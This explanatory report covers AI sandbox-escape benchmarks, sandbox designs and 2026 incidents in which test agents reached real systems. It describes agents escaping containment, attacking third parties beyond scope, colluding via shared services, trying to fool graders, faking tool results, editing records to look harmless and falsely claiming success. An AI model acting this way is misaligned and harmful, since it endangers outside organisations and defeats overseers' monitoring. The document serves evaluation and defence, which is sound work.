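Rules on an agent's actions only work if the agent can't reach the software that enforces them. An agent that can run its own code might escape its sandbox, and could then change the rules, read passwords stored outside or delete the log. To find out how likely this is, testers put an agent in a sandbox, tell it to escape and see whether it can.

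Few public tests of this kind exist. A July 2026 survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, lists only six papers on escape and related attacks. One of them introduces SandboxEscapeBench, which Marchand and colleagues at the University of Oxford and AISI released in March 2026. The benchmark is well documented, and its results changed a great deal within a few months.

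### A container inside a virtual machine

An escape test is risky for the tester, because an agent that succeeds is loose on the tester's computer. SandboxEscapeBench deals with this by nesting one sandbox in another:

1. The test software starts a virtual machine and saves a secret string, the flag, in a file there.
2. It starts a container inside the virtual machine and gives the container a deliberate weakness.
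3. The model, which runs elsewhere, gets a tool that executes commands in the container. Its instructions say that it is in a container, that it should get out, and where the flag is. They don't say what the weakness is.
4. The model works until it submits the flag or uses up its budget of tokens.
5. The scorer compares the submitted string with the flag, and only an exact match counts.

An agent that escapes the container is still inside the virtual machine, which has no known weaknesses of its own. The flag can't ordinarily be read from inside the container, so an agent that can quote it has almost certainly escaped. Scoring requires this kind of evidence because some models falsely claim success. DeepSeek-R1 did so in 70% of the failed runs that the researchers checked for false claims.

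The researchers also wrote a working solution for every task and ran the test after giving the model the solution. This confirmed that each task was solvable, so a failure couldn't be due to a broken test.

### Eighteen planted weaknesses

The 18 tasks cover three layers of the software that containers depend on:

| Layer | Tasks | Kinds of weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestration (manages groups of containers) | 4 | Excessive permissions, exposed services, flaws in management tools |
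| Runtime (starts and configures each container) | 8 | Excessive privileges, access to host folders or to the service that controls containers, known software flaws |
| Kernel | 6 | Poor separation from the host's processes, known kernel flaws |

Each task also has a difficulty level from 1 to 5, based on how long a security professional with experience of container escapes would need. Level 1 tasks would take less than ten minutes and involve obvious misconfigurations. Level 5 tasks would take one to two hours and involve flaws that require a deep understanding of the system. There are three tasks each at levels 1, 2 and 5, seven at level 3 and two at level 4.

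One expert set the levels, and two others rated the tasks independently. The raters never differed by more than two levels, but each pair chose the same level for only 9 to 11 of the 18 tasks. The levels are therefore a rough guide to difficulty for humans, and the later results suggest they are a worse guide for models.

Every weakness is publicly documented, and some are about a decade old. Marchand and colleagues chose known weaknesses so that each model would face the same fixed test. But models may have read about all of them in training.

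### The first results

Each model ran every task five times, for 90 runs, with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per run. At levels 1 and 2, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 escaped in every run that produced a score. These results matter most in practice because, according to AISI, the weaknesses can easily arise in developer tools, improvised test set-ups and quickly built agent prototypes.

At level 3, each model succeeded in 14 of 35 runs (40%). Each solved the same three tasks in 14 of 15 runs and never solved the other four. The average is therefore a poor guide to any single task, as it was for the injection attacks that all succeeded in one scenario.

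The paper's text reports no successes at levels 4 and 5, but its full results list two successful runs by Opus 4.5 on a single level 5 task. Opus 4.5 had found an unintended way through that task during development, which may explain the discrepancy. Five failures in five runs also don't rule out a substantial success rate, since the researchers' 95% confidence interval for the true rate still extends to 43%.

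The paper gives Opus 4.5's overall result as 49%, 52% and 56% in different places. In the full results, 44 of the 90 planned runs succeeded, which is 49%. The 52% appears to leave out six runs that ended in errors. The 56% matches the 10 out of 18 tasks that the model solved at least once. The 49% is the best figure to compare with other models' success rates because it gives a task solved once in five runs less weight than one solved every time, although it also counts a few interrupted runs as failures.

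Many escape attempts cost only about a dollar. The success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each tenfold increase in tokens added about the same number of percentage points. This trend holds for the tasks as a group. On a single task, a model may fail until it has enough tokens to finish a necessary step, and then succeed nearly every time.

The researchers also tried telling the models which weakness was present. Opus 4.5's success rate on the hard tasks doubled, so part of its difficulty had been finding the weakness. GPT-5 improved very little.

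### When a model won't try

GPT-5.2 succeeded in 27% of runs, compared with 50% for the older GPT-5. Marchand and colleagues suggest that a change in training may have made the newer model a worse agent, but their own checks suggest that it often gave up or refused. GPT-5.2 stopped using its tools before its budget ran out in 92% of the failures they examined, and about 46% of all its runs contained wording that looked like a refusal. The Claude models nearly always kept going until they ran out of tokens.

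GPT-5.2's score may therefore reflect its willingness to attempt an escape more than its ability. A reluctant agent can look incapable in an escape test, much as an agent that tries to obey an attacker and fails can look resistant in an injection test. A different prompt or further training might remove the reluctance, so a low score is reassuring only if the model really tried to escape.

The test also can't show whether an agent would try to escape without being told to. Answering that requires evidence from real deployments.

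### Claude Mythos Preview and saturation

Within two months of publication, developers had released several stronger models, and Marchand and colleagues updated the paper. Anthropic's restricted model Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, solved every task at least once and succeeded in 76 of 90 runs (84%). These are the results for three of the newer models:

| Level | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
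|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 100% | 87% | 100% |
| 3 | 69% | 66% | 86% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| 5 | 33% | 47% | 87% |
| All runs | 66% | 64% | 84% |

The newer models could use up to 100 million tokens per run, 40 times the first group's limit. Since success rises with the limit, some of the increase from Opus 4.5's 49% to Mythos Preview's 84% probably comes from the extra tokens. Comparisons among the newer models are fairer because they all had the same limit.

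All three models did better at level 5 than at level 4. There were only two level 4 tasks, so this could be peculiar to them, and at least one of the other two experts had rated each of them a level lower. Either way, the time a task would take a person didn't predict which tasks the models did worst on.

Marchand and colleagues say that Mythos Preview saturates the public benchmark, meaning that it scores so close to the maximum that the benchmark can no longer separate it from better models. A model much better at escaping could only solve the same 18 tasks a little more consistently. These containers all had a weakness to find, so the result doesn't show that Mythos Preview can escape from every container. AISI keeps a private set of tasks for its own evaluations, which may still distinguish between strong models.

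### Why a crash counts as a failure

In all 14 of Mythos Preview's failed runs, the agent broke its environment so badly that it could not continue. The same happened in 20 of Opus 4.6's 31 failures and 15 of GPT-5.5's 32. The newer models had 75 such runs in total. In 18 of them the whole virtual machine stopped responding, usually after an attack on the kernel, and in the other 57 something inside it broke.

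The benchmark counts these runs as failures because the agent never submitted the flag. A crash may mean an attack was close to working, but it doesn't prove the agent could have read anything outside the container. If crashes counted as escapes, an agent could get a high score just by damaging the machine.

This rule is right for measuring escapes, but it probably makes the strongest models look less capable than they are. Some of Mythos Preview's 14 failures might have been successes if the agent could have restarted the machine and tried again, as an attacker with many identical targets effectively can. Crashes also kept models from getting the full benefit of the larger budgets. In the runs that GPT-5.5 broke, it typically did so after only 5% of its turns, and the rest were useless.

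A crash is itself harmful to someone running an agent if other work depends on the same machine. It is also easy to notice, unlike a quiet escape.

### Unintended ways out

While developing the benchmark, Marchand and colleagues found four unplanned routes to the flag. Two relied on default login details in the software that managed the virtual machine. The other two used a known kernel flaw other than the one the task was meant to test. In one case, a model explicitly considered both flaws and chose the one the designers had overlooked.

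Such shortcuts make a score hard to interpret, because success on a task rated 5 may show only level 3 ability if the task contains an easier way out. The researchers closed all four routes and read the records of successful escapes to look for more. They needed to read the records because the scorer checks only whether the flag is correct, not how the agent got it.

The shortcuts are also evidence about sandboxes, because security specialists building an escape test left easy ways out without noticing. To an operator, an unplanned escape is just as serious as a planned one. It invalidates the measurement of a particular skill, but it still shows that the sandbox failed to contain the agent.

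*Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) argues that a test environment has to be more secure than the target inside it. If an agent has to find a subtle flaw in a well-reviewed cryptographic library, and the test runs on an ordinary Linux system, breaking out of the container and reading the answers may be easier than finding the flaw. The paper notes that current benchmarks rely almost entirely on the agent choosing to do the task as intended. Making the environment secure enough gets harder as agents improve, and it is necessary for any test that gives an agent a computer, even if the test isn't about escape.

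### Measuring the agent or measuring the sandbox

Whether an escape succeeds depends on the agent's ability and the sandbox's strength. SandboxEscapeBench measures ability by testing different models on the same sandboxes. To measure strength, a tester would run the same capable attacker against different sandboxes. Mythos Preview's 84% therefore isn't an estimate of its chance of escaping a properly configured container.

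The benchmark also leaves out monitoring, so the agent has no need to be stealthy. A real operator might notice it probing for weaknesses and shut it down. But the agent's simple harness, which has no web search or long-term memory, makes escape harder. Marchand and colleagues think an agent with a more sophisticated harness might do better.

*SandboxBench*, part of the public Inspect Evals collection built on AISI's evaluation framework, covers a wider range of failures than SandboxEscapeBench. Eight of its 15 challenges test whether an agent can escape from a container, three whether it can send data out past network restrictions, and four whether it can find planted passwords and other secrets. The escape challenges are also stricter than SandboxEscapeBench's, because the agent has to write a specified file on the host, not just read one.

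SandboxBench's published scores are for older models. With hints in the instructions, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 11 of the 15 challenges. Seven of the escape challenges have a planted weakness, and GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all passed the same five of them. Since GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024 and the other two are much stronger, these challenges are of little use for measuring differences in ability. Faults in the test setup also caused some failures. One escape challenge's container lacked a component that the intended route required, and one secret-finding challenge lacked the simulated service it was supposed to test.

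The eighth escape challenge uses a default container with no deliberate weakness, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did not escape from it. SandboxBench also lets people substitute their own sandbox for the one supplied, so they can test how secure theirs is. Inspect Evals warns that a "contained" verdict can mean either that the sandbox blocked the agent or that the agent never properly tried to escape. A "contained" verdict for a weak model is therefore almost no evidence that the sandbox is secure, though an escape by any model proves that it has a vulnerability.

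Researchers can also examine a sandbox without an agent inside it. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) compares five products on six properties. Three use microVMs, which are stripped-down virtual machines. One uses gVisor, a program that handles many of the sandboxed code's requests in place of the kernel. The fifth uses an ordinary container.

They first counted how many different kinds of request each product made to the host's kernel while running the same demanding program. Fewer kinds generally mean fewer places for an attack to get through. The microVMs made 8, 13 and 25, gVisor made 41 and the container made 62. Then they checked 14 kernel features that past attacks had exploited, to see which ones code inside the sandbox could reach. This gave a different order:

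| Product type | Kinds of request to the host's kernel | Risky features reachable, out of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| MicroVM (arrakis) | 8 | 12 |
| MicroVM (e2b) | 13 | 7 |
| MicroVM (microsandbox) | 25 | 11 |
| gVisor | 41 | 5 |
| Container (daytona) | 62 | 11 |

A reachable feature isn't necessarily exploitable, and code in a microVM reaches the sandbox's own kernel before it can reach the host's. But the table does show why Andronchik and Lokhmakov refuse to combine their measures into one ranking, since the product with the fewest kinds of request also has the largest number of risky features within reach.

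Updates mattered as much as architecture. The developers of the underlying software usually had a fix ready on the day they announced a flaw. Products built on that software took from zero to more than 471 days to include the fix, and some didn't disclose which version they ran. One microVM engine had no published vulnerabilities, but that mainly shows that few people have looked for them, since the engine had no public programme of automated bug-hunting and no academic study.

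### Virtual machines as the minimum

Marchand and colleagues advise developers to treat ordinary containers as insufficient by default and a virtual machine as the minimum. They had found no model that used a previously unknown flaw, and they originally concluded that correctly configured, up-to-date containers were still adequate for the models of the time. They went further because models were improving quickly and real containers are often poorly configured and out of date.

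By August 2026, an ordinary virtual machine was no longer a safe minimum for the most capable models. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) describes a test in which the security company gave GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model, the task of reading a file outside a virtual machine. The tester used the set-up he would normally rely on for sandboxing, and strengthened it after each round:

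| State of the computer | Outcome | Flaws the agent used |
|---|---|---|
| As the tester found it | The host crashed | A recently disclosed flaw |
| Updated with the operating system's latest packages | Escape | Flaws already public, but not fixed in those packages |
| Virtual-machine software rebuilt from the newest source code, with few features | Escape | Three previously unknown flaws and one with a fix that the system hadn't received |

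Trail of Bits counts three escapes. Only two count under SandboxEscapeBench's rule, because the agent never got the file in the first round. The tester had no doubt it would have succeeded with more work. The last round took about 12 hours with very little human help.

One tester ran this experiment on one computer, so it gives no success rate. Some of the computer's protections against hardware flaws were off, though the agent's attempt to use this was too unreliable to help. The agent also started outside the virtual machine and connected to it, so that it could continue after a crash. This gave it a chance to cheat, which the tester accepted because he could inspect the final method. But a single genuine escape is enough to show that the boundary can fail. The last round is the most worrying because three of the four flaws had no fix when the agent found them, although an update for the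 fourth might have blocked this attack.

The same agent did not escape from Firecracker, a microVM designed to expose as little as possible to the code inside. But it crashed the host through kernel flaws that already had fixes, and the tester thinks it might have escaped with more time. Trail of Bits recommends such minimal virtual machines, along with fast updates, few privileges, active monitoring, limited running time and a fresh environment for every use. Monitoring and time limits matter because the escapes took hours of trial and error, which gives an operator a chance to intervene.

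Agents have also begun to break into well-defended systems where testers have planted no way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that, with cyber safeguards off, both models compromised a simulated company network of this kind in every completed run.

Some designers now assume that an agent will take over its virtual machine. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) puts the rules, passwords and logs in a second virtual machine, which the processor isolates from both the agent's machine and the host. The agent's machine can reach files and the network only through the second one. An agent that controls its whole operating system should still be unable to change the rules or erase the logs of its actions.

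In tests on a development board, network throughput fell by 51% to 70%, while the added delay for short messages and the loss of file-system performance stayed under 15%. Abdollahi and colleagues expect these slowdowns to make little difference to typical agent tasks. The guarantees depend on the hardware, its firmware and the second virtual machine being sound, and they don't cover harmful actions that the rules permit. The evaluation measured speed and checked that the system worked, but didn't test it against a capable agent trying to escape.

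## What did the real sandbox failures of 2026 show?

The agents in SandboxEscapeBench were told to escape. Between April and September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and AISI disclosed cases in which agents under test reached real systems outside the test, mostly without being told to. In the earliest case, the tester had asked for an escape. OpenAI's agents exploited a previously unknown software flaw, Claude models found an internet connection left open by mistake, and AISI had given its agents internet access on purpose.

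### Claude Mythos Preview: an escape on request

The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, which Anthropic published in April, describes a test of an earlier version of the model. A simulated user gave the model a secured sandbox computer and told it to escape and send a message to the researcher running the test. Anthropic had intended the computer to reach only a few predetermined services, but the model gained broad internet access and sent the message. According to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026), the researcher learned of the escape when the email arrived.

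The result shows that the sandbox was weaker than its designers thought, but not that the model would have tried to leave unprompted. However, the model went beyond its instructions by posting details online of what it had done. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company has used its own models to look for weaknesses in its sandboxes since it developed Mythos Preview.

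### OpenAI: an unknown flaw in a shared service

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can turn software flaws into working attacks, with its usual cyber safeguards switched off to measure the models' full ability. It considered the test environment "highly isolated". Agents had no direct internet access and could install software packages only through an internal service.

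All the agents shared that service, which had flaws that neither OpenAI nor the vendor knew about. They used it to reach the internet and exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep each run separate. Between 11 and 13 July, they compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

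Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible. OpenAI made the connection partly by luck. According to its August incident report, an alert on 19 July flagged agents' attacks on OpenAI's own research systems, which had played no part in the Hugging Face intrusion. While investigating that alert, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials and contacted the company, which had already replaced two of the credentials.

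OpenAI had missed earlier signals:

- In May, agents began leaving notes for one another in the package service, and by 26 May some had used it to reach the internet. An internal team noticed both at around that time.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the service to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. On-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop.
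- On 5 July, after heavy agent activity had crashed the service, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, closed some of its weaknesses and resumed cyber tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day.

After the July discovery, OpenAI stopped ExploitGym, removed the package service from the research environment and shut down the research model behind most of the attack. It now requires virtual machines and two independent layers of network control for high-risk work. The network controls matter at least as much as the virtual machines, because the agents got out through a service they had permission to use.

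### Anthropic: a connection left open by mistake

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs. Anthropic began the review on 23 July and found three incidents the next day. In each, Claude was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the task is to break into a made-up target and find a hidden piece of information. The prompt described the environment as a simulation with no internet access. But the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which supplied the environment, so Claude had no barrier to break through.

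Three models were involved:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed before the public registry removed it about an hour later.
- An internal research model broke into a company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

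Anthropic could at first reach only two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. In September, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) added a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in an environment from the same supplier.

Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the environment's configuration, and had generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts afterwards. It has since added a classifier that blocks escape attempts before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It also asks outsiders who test pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to block internet access by default, check the configuration before every evaluation and confirm that each task has a solution. Prompts should include an instruction not to use the internet,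 rather than a statement that the model has no access.

### AISI: internet access on purpose

AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, describes a test of seven models on two simulated networks inside virtual machines. None of the agents tried to break out of the sandbox. But AISI had given them open internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. It assumed that the agents would use the internet only for the exercise.

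In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of these, in 9 of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to support the request. A human maintainer refused the request. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on someone being alert.

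The activity began on 25 July. On 28 July, general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. AISI ended the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour. It disabled access to the models for all users later that day, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. Testers must now justify internet access each time. AISI is also adding finer network controls and monitoring that can block actions during a run.

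### What outside reviewers could examine

Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research worked on OpenAI's premises to investigate the Hugging Face incident. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The internal research model ran about 95% of the agents involved, and GPT-5.6 Sol about 5%.

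Wijk and colleagues also concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it, since many were already confident that their tasks were impossible. This corrected OpenAI's first account, which said that the agents were after the test's solutions.

The reviewers had six days on site and no say over several important limits. OpenAI restricted the review to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the activity in May and the later attacks on OpenAI's own systems. Nearly all the transcripts the reviewers read dated from 7 July or later. The review also didn't cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its investigation or its planned fixes. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but the reviewers say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. They took no payment, though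 they used roughly $400,000 in free credits to run OpenAI's models. The review is therefore good evidence of what the agents did in July, but it can't show whether OpenAI should have caught them sooner.

Even the July evidence has weaknesses. The reviewers had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the reading. Sol had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it misled them. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had also faked some tool results, apparently as small experiments. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. That seems compatible with the faked results only if those logs differ from the transcripts the reviewers received.

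METR has also agreed to investigate all four Claude incidents, with access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks. AISI intends to have METR review its incident too.

### Why the models continued

An open internet connection explains how an agent could reach a stranger's computer, but not why the agent attacked it. In July, Anthropic considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model doesn't act as its developers intend. After all, the models had been told in their prompts that there was no internet access.

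By September, Anthropic had changed its mind, and it now attributes the incidents partly to "biased reasoning", meaning that a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on, and partly to recklessness, a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. The best evidence comes from Mythos 5. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the tool results from its incident one at a time, they judged 79% to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such signs in its reasoning for about 1% of its actions.

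Anthropic also reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to the attack. With stronger evidence that the environment was real, the model acknowledged that the target might be real in 88% of reruns, up from about 11%. It still went ahead roughly 45% of the time, about as often as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from using its original route. Because the model was already heading towards an attack when the reruns began, they don't show how often it would start one.

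Telling the model what is in scope helps, but the effect fades. Mythos 5 stopped immediately 90% of the time when a reminder of the permitted systems was the last thing it had read, and 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier. OpenAI's agents also had clear instructions about which vulnerability to use. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the Hugging Face attack as out of scope and unethical, but joined because they thought it would help the group.

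Impossible tasks seem to have made the failures worse. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks (22%) in OpenAI's tests, but these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. At AISI, faulty prompts made some agents believe that they had no permitted way to succeed, although agents also overstepped in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI can't yet say when its agents understood that they were acting on the real world.

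Training may have taught the models to respond to such obstacles by cheating. OpenAI found that attempts to probe off-limits infrastructure increased during one of the training runs behind its research model, and that successful attempts sometimes earned a reward. Anthropic tested this explanation by training a model on 80 environments in which cheating was possible. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked outside systems more than Anthropic's public models did. Rewarding cheating can therefore produce this behaviour, but the experiment doesn't show how much it contributed to any particular incident.

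### A test of staying within the authorised target

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of its next major model, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. Neither injection tests nor escape tests measure this behaviour.

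However, OpenAI cautions that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's in tests where the model is explicitly told to evade monitoring, although Astra still seems to struggle to hide the reasoning that complex tasks require. Harder monitoring is awkward for OpenAI because its main improvement in detection since July has been to monitor models' reasoning more widely. OpenAI also says that monitoring cannot replace alignment, so it doesn't want to depend on catching a model that oversteps.

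The announcement also doesn't give the number of cases behind the zero. By the rule of three, zero in 100 cases would still allow a true rate of up to 3%. OpenAI designed the test around one known incident, so the next failure may look different. The result also doesn't apply to every related model. An internal model from Astra's family, with different later training, took part in the July attacks on OpenAI's own systems.

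In preliminary experiments, OpenAI's production harness and system prompt reduced attacks on out-of-scope infrastructure more than a hundredfold, so the 48% for Sol isn't the rate to expect in ordinary use either.

In Anthropic's nearest equivalent to OpenAI's test, a simulation based on the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is unsure how they would behave in a real one. The tests differ too much to compare Anthropic's 30% directly with OpenAI's zero.

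### How long detection took

Time to detection is a useful measure because an agent can do more damage the longer nobody stops it. These are the delays before each operator learned what its agents had done:

| Incident | Activity began | Operator found out | Delay | What led to the discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | 25 July | 28 July | 3 days | A general security alert |
| OpenAI, attack on Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | 9 days | An alert about other activity |
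| Claude, earliest of the first three | April | 24 July | About 3 months | A review after OpenAI's disclosure |
| Claude, fourth incident | January | August | About 7 months | Collecting transcripts for METR |

The length of the delay depends on the event it is measured from. AISI achieved containment within an hour of the alert, but the alert came three days after the first unsanctioned action. OpenAI's delay of nine days becomes 12 if measured from 8 July, when agents regained internet access, and 55 if measured from their first access in May.

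Detection also achieves little if nobody acts on it. OpenAI's responders knew on 27 June that agents were misusing the package service, but the run continued. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors finding concerning activity. It expects responders to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. A test of detection should therefore record the time until the agent stops, as well as the time until the alert.

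OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI made this claim already knowing what to look for, and it also depends on whoever received the page stopping the run.

Anthropic reported that its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour in its incidents. The cyber classifiers from Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three main incidents, and auto mode would have blocked two of them. But new monitors that review the model's reasoning after a run would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, which worries Anthropic most, because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated.

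### What a large search can miss

Anthropic's first review covered about 141,000 transcripts but was still incomplete. The company had used an AI agent to search for runs that might have had internet access, and the search missed a whole set of them. Staff discovered the gap in August, and the fourth incident was in the missing set.

The second search covered roughly 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%, for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

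This is much stronger evidence than the first search, but finding four known cases is a limited check. All four came from one supplier's environments and had the same basic cause, so a search that finds them all could still miss other kinds of incident. The search also relied on Claude's judgement in the second stage, and the Mythos 5 incident shows that a model's reasoning can mislead a model reviewing it. Planting varied examples in the logs and counting how many the search finds would give a better estimate of how many incidents it misses.

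METR (2026) also checked its own tests and reported in August that an initial scan had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. It promised a fuller update.

Searches also depend on records that the agent can't change. When someone publicly challenged the malicious code in AISI's incident, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cites this as a reason to keep independent records. Wijk and colleagues faced a similar problem at OpenAI, where agents had gained administrator access to the systems holding their messages before staff copied the messages. The reviewers thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages in any important way, but could not rule it out.

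## How can an agent's actions be verified automatically?

A sandbox can't distinguish a correct refund from a wrong one, because the agent uses the same permitted tool for both. Telling them apart requires a check on the action itself or on its result. Suppose an online shop lets its customer-service agent "refund orders up to $100" without asking anyone. A customer paid $160 for two lamps, one arrived broken, and the agent is about to refund $80 to the card that paid for them. The shop can check the agent in four ways:

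| Check | When it happens | What it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final state | After the task, usually in a test | The database contains the expected $80 refund and no other change | A broken rule on the way to the right result |
| Written rule | Before the tool call runs | This refund is within the limit | A refund on the wrong order |
| Proof | Before anyone uses the software | The refund program can't exceed the limit for any input the proof covers | A limit that isn't what the shop meant |
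| Tamper-evident record | After the action | Which refunds the agent recorded, and that nobody has altered the entries since | Refunds that never reached the record |

### Comparing the final state with the right answer

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test of this kind. It has 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. A language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent can't see. The agent has a set of tools and a document of company rules. When the conversation ends, ordinary code compares the database with the one correct outcome and checks that the agent's messages contained any figures the customer needed. The agent passes only if both checks succeed.

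In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items, and asks how much each option would save. If only one is possible, the customer prefers whichever saves more. The agent passes if it returns the bottle, changes nothing else in the database and mentions both amounts, $54.04 and $41.64.

Final-state checks need tasks with a single correct outcome. Yao and colleagues looked for ambiguous instructions by running each shop task more than 40 times and examining the ones the model rarely or never solved. In a live shop, the right refund for each conversation isn't known in advance, so these checks are mostly a way to test an agent before deployment. A shop can still search its live records for results that should never occur, such as a refund larger than the order.

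The comparison also leaves out the steps the agent took. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent can pass even if it breaks the rules by issuing a return without the customer's confirmation. Lookups don't affect the result either, because reading doesn't change the database, so an agent that opened another customer's order history before issuing the correct refund would get the same score as one that didn't.

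An agent may get a high score without using the rules. Without the rules document, GPT-4o's success on the shop tasks fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%, so common sense was enough for most of the tasks it could do. On the airline tasks, where the rules are harder to guess, its success fell from 33.2% to 10.8%.

*When Interfaces Speak* (2026) compares several grading methods. Some benchmarks check directly for broken rules. ToolSandbox, which has 1,032 scenarios, checks intermediate steps as well as the final one, and also checks for forbidden events. AppWorld, which has 750 tasks in nine simulated apps, checks whether the agent completed the task and whether it made unintended changes. For the refund agent, a forbidden event could be any refund made before the customer has confirmed it. An agent that issued one would fail even if the amount was right.

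### The chance of passing every time

A shop gets the same kind of request thousands of times, so one success is weak evidence that the agent is ready. Yao and colleagues therefore report pass^k, the chance that *k* independent runs of the same task all succeed, averaged over the tasks. Coding benchmarks often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* runs succeeds. That makes sense when a programmer can keep only the best attempt, which a shop can't do once its agent has issued a wrong refund.

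If every run succeeds with probability *p*, then

pass^k = *p*^*k*

With *p* at 90% and eight runs, this is 0.9^8, or about 43%. For the same agent, pass@8 would be almost 100%.

To estimate pass^k for a task, testers run it *n* times, count the successes *c*, and calculate the share of all possible groups of *k* runs that contain no failure:

C(*c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. With ten runs, the estimate for *k* = 8 is 100% if all succeed, but 9 ÷ 45, or 20%, if one fails. Because a single failure changes the estimate so much, it is very rough for any one task, and only the average over many tasks is of much use.

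As with repeated attacks, the average success rate doesn't determine what happens over many runs. In 2024, GPT-4o passed about 61% of the shop tasks in a single run, and its pass^8 was just under 25%. If it had had the same 61% chance on every task, its pass^8 would have been 2%, so it was evidently reliable on some tasks and much less so on others. A shop can manage this more easily than equal unreliability on all tasks, because it can send the difficult kinds of request to its staff.

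*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) recommends τ-bench for measuring consistency because its database comparison gives an unambiguous result. τ-bench's successor, τ²-bench, adds 114 telecom tasks in which the customer can also use tools, according to *MUA-RL* (2025). The comparison is less straightforward for these tasks because the final state no longer depends on the agent's actions alone.

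### When the grader is wrong

An unambiguous verdict can still be mistaken. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), the researchers present the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which separates two ways for a test to go wrong:

- Task validity means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the test is meant to measure. A shortcut or an impossible task breaks this condition.
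- Outcome validity means that the grader's verdict really shows whether the agent succeeded. A grader that accepts wrong answers or rejects right ones breaks it.

Of the ten popular benchmarks assessed with the checklist, seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had weaknesses in how they reported results.

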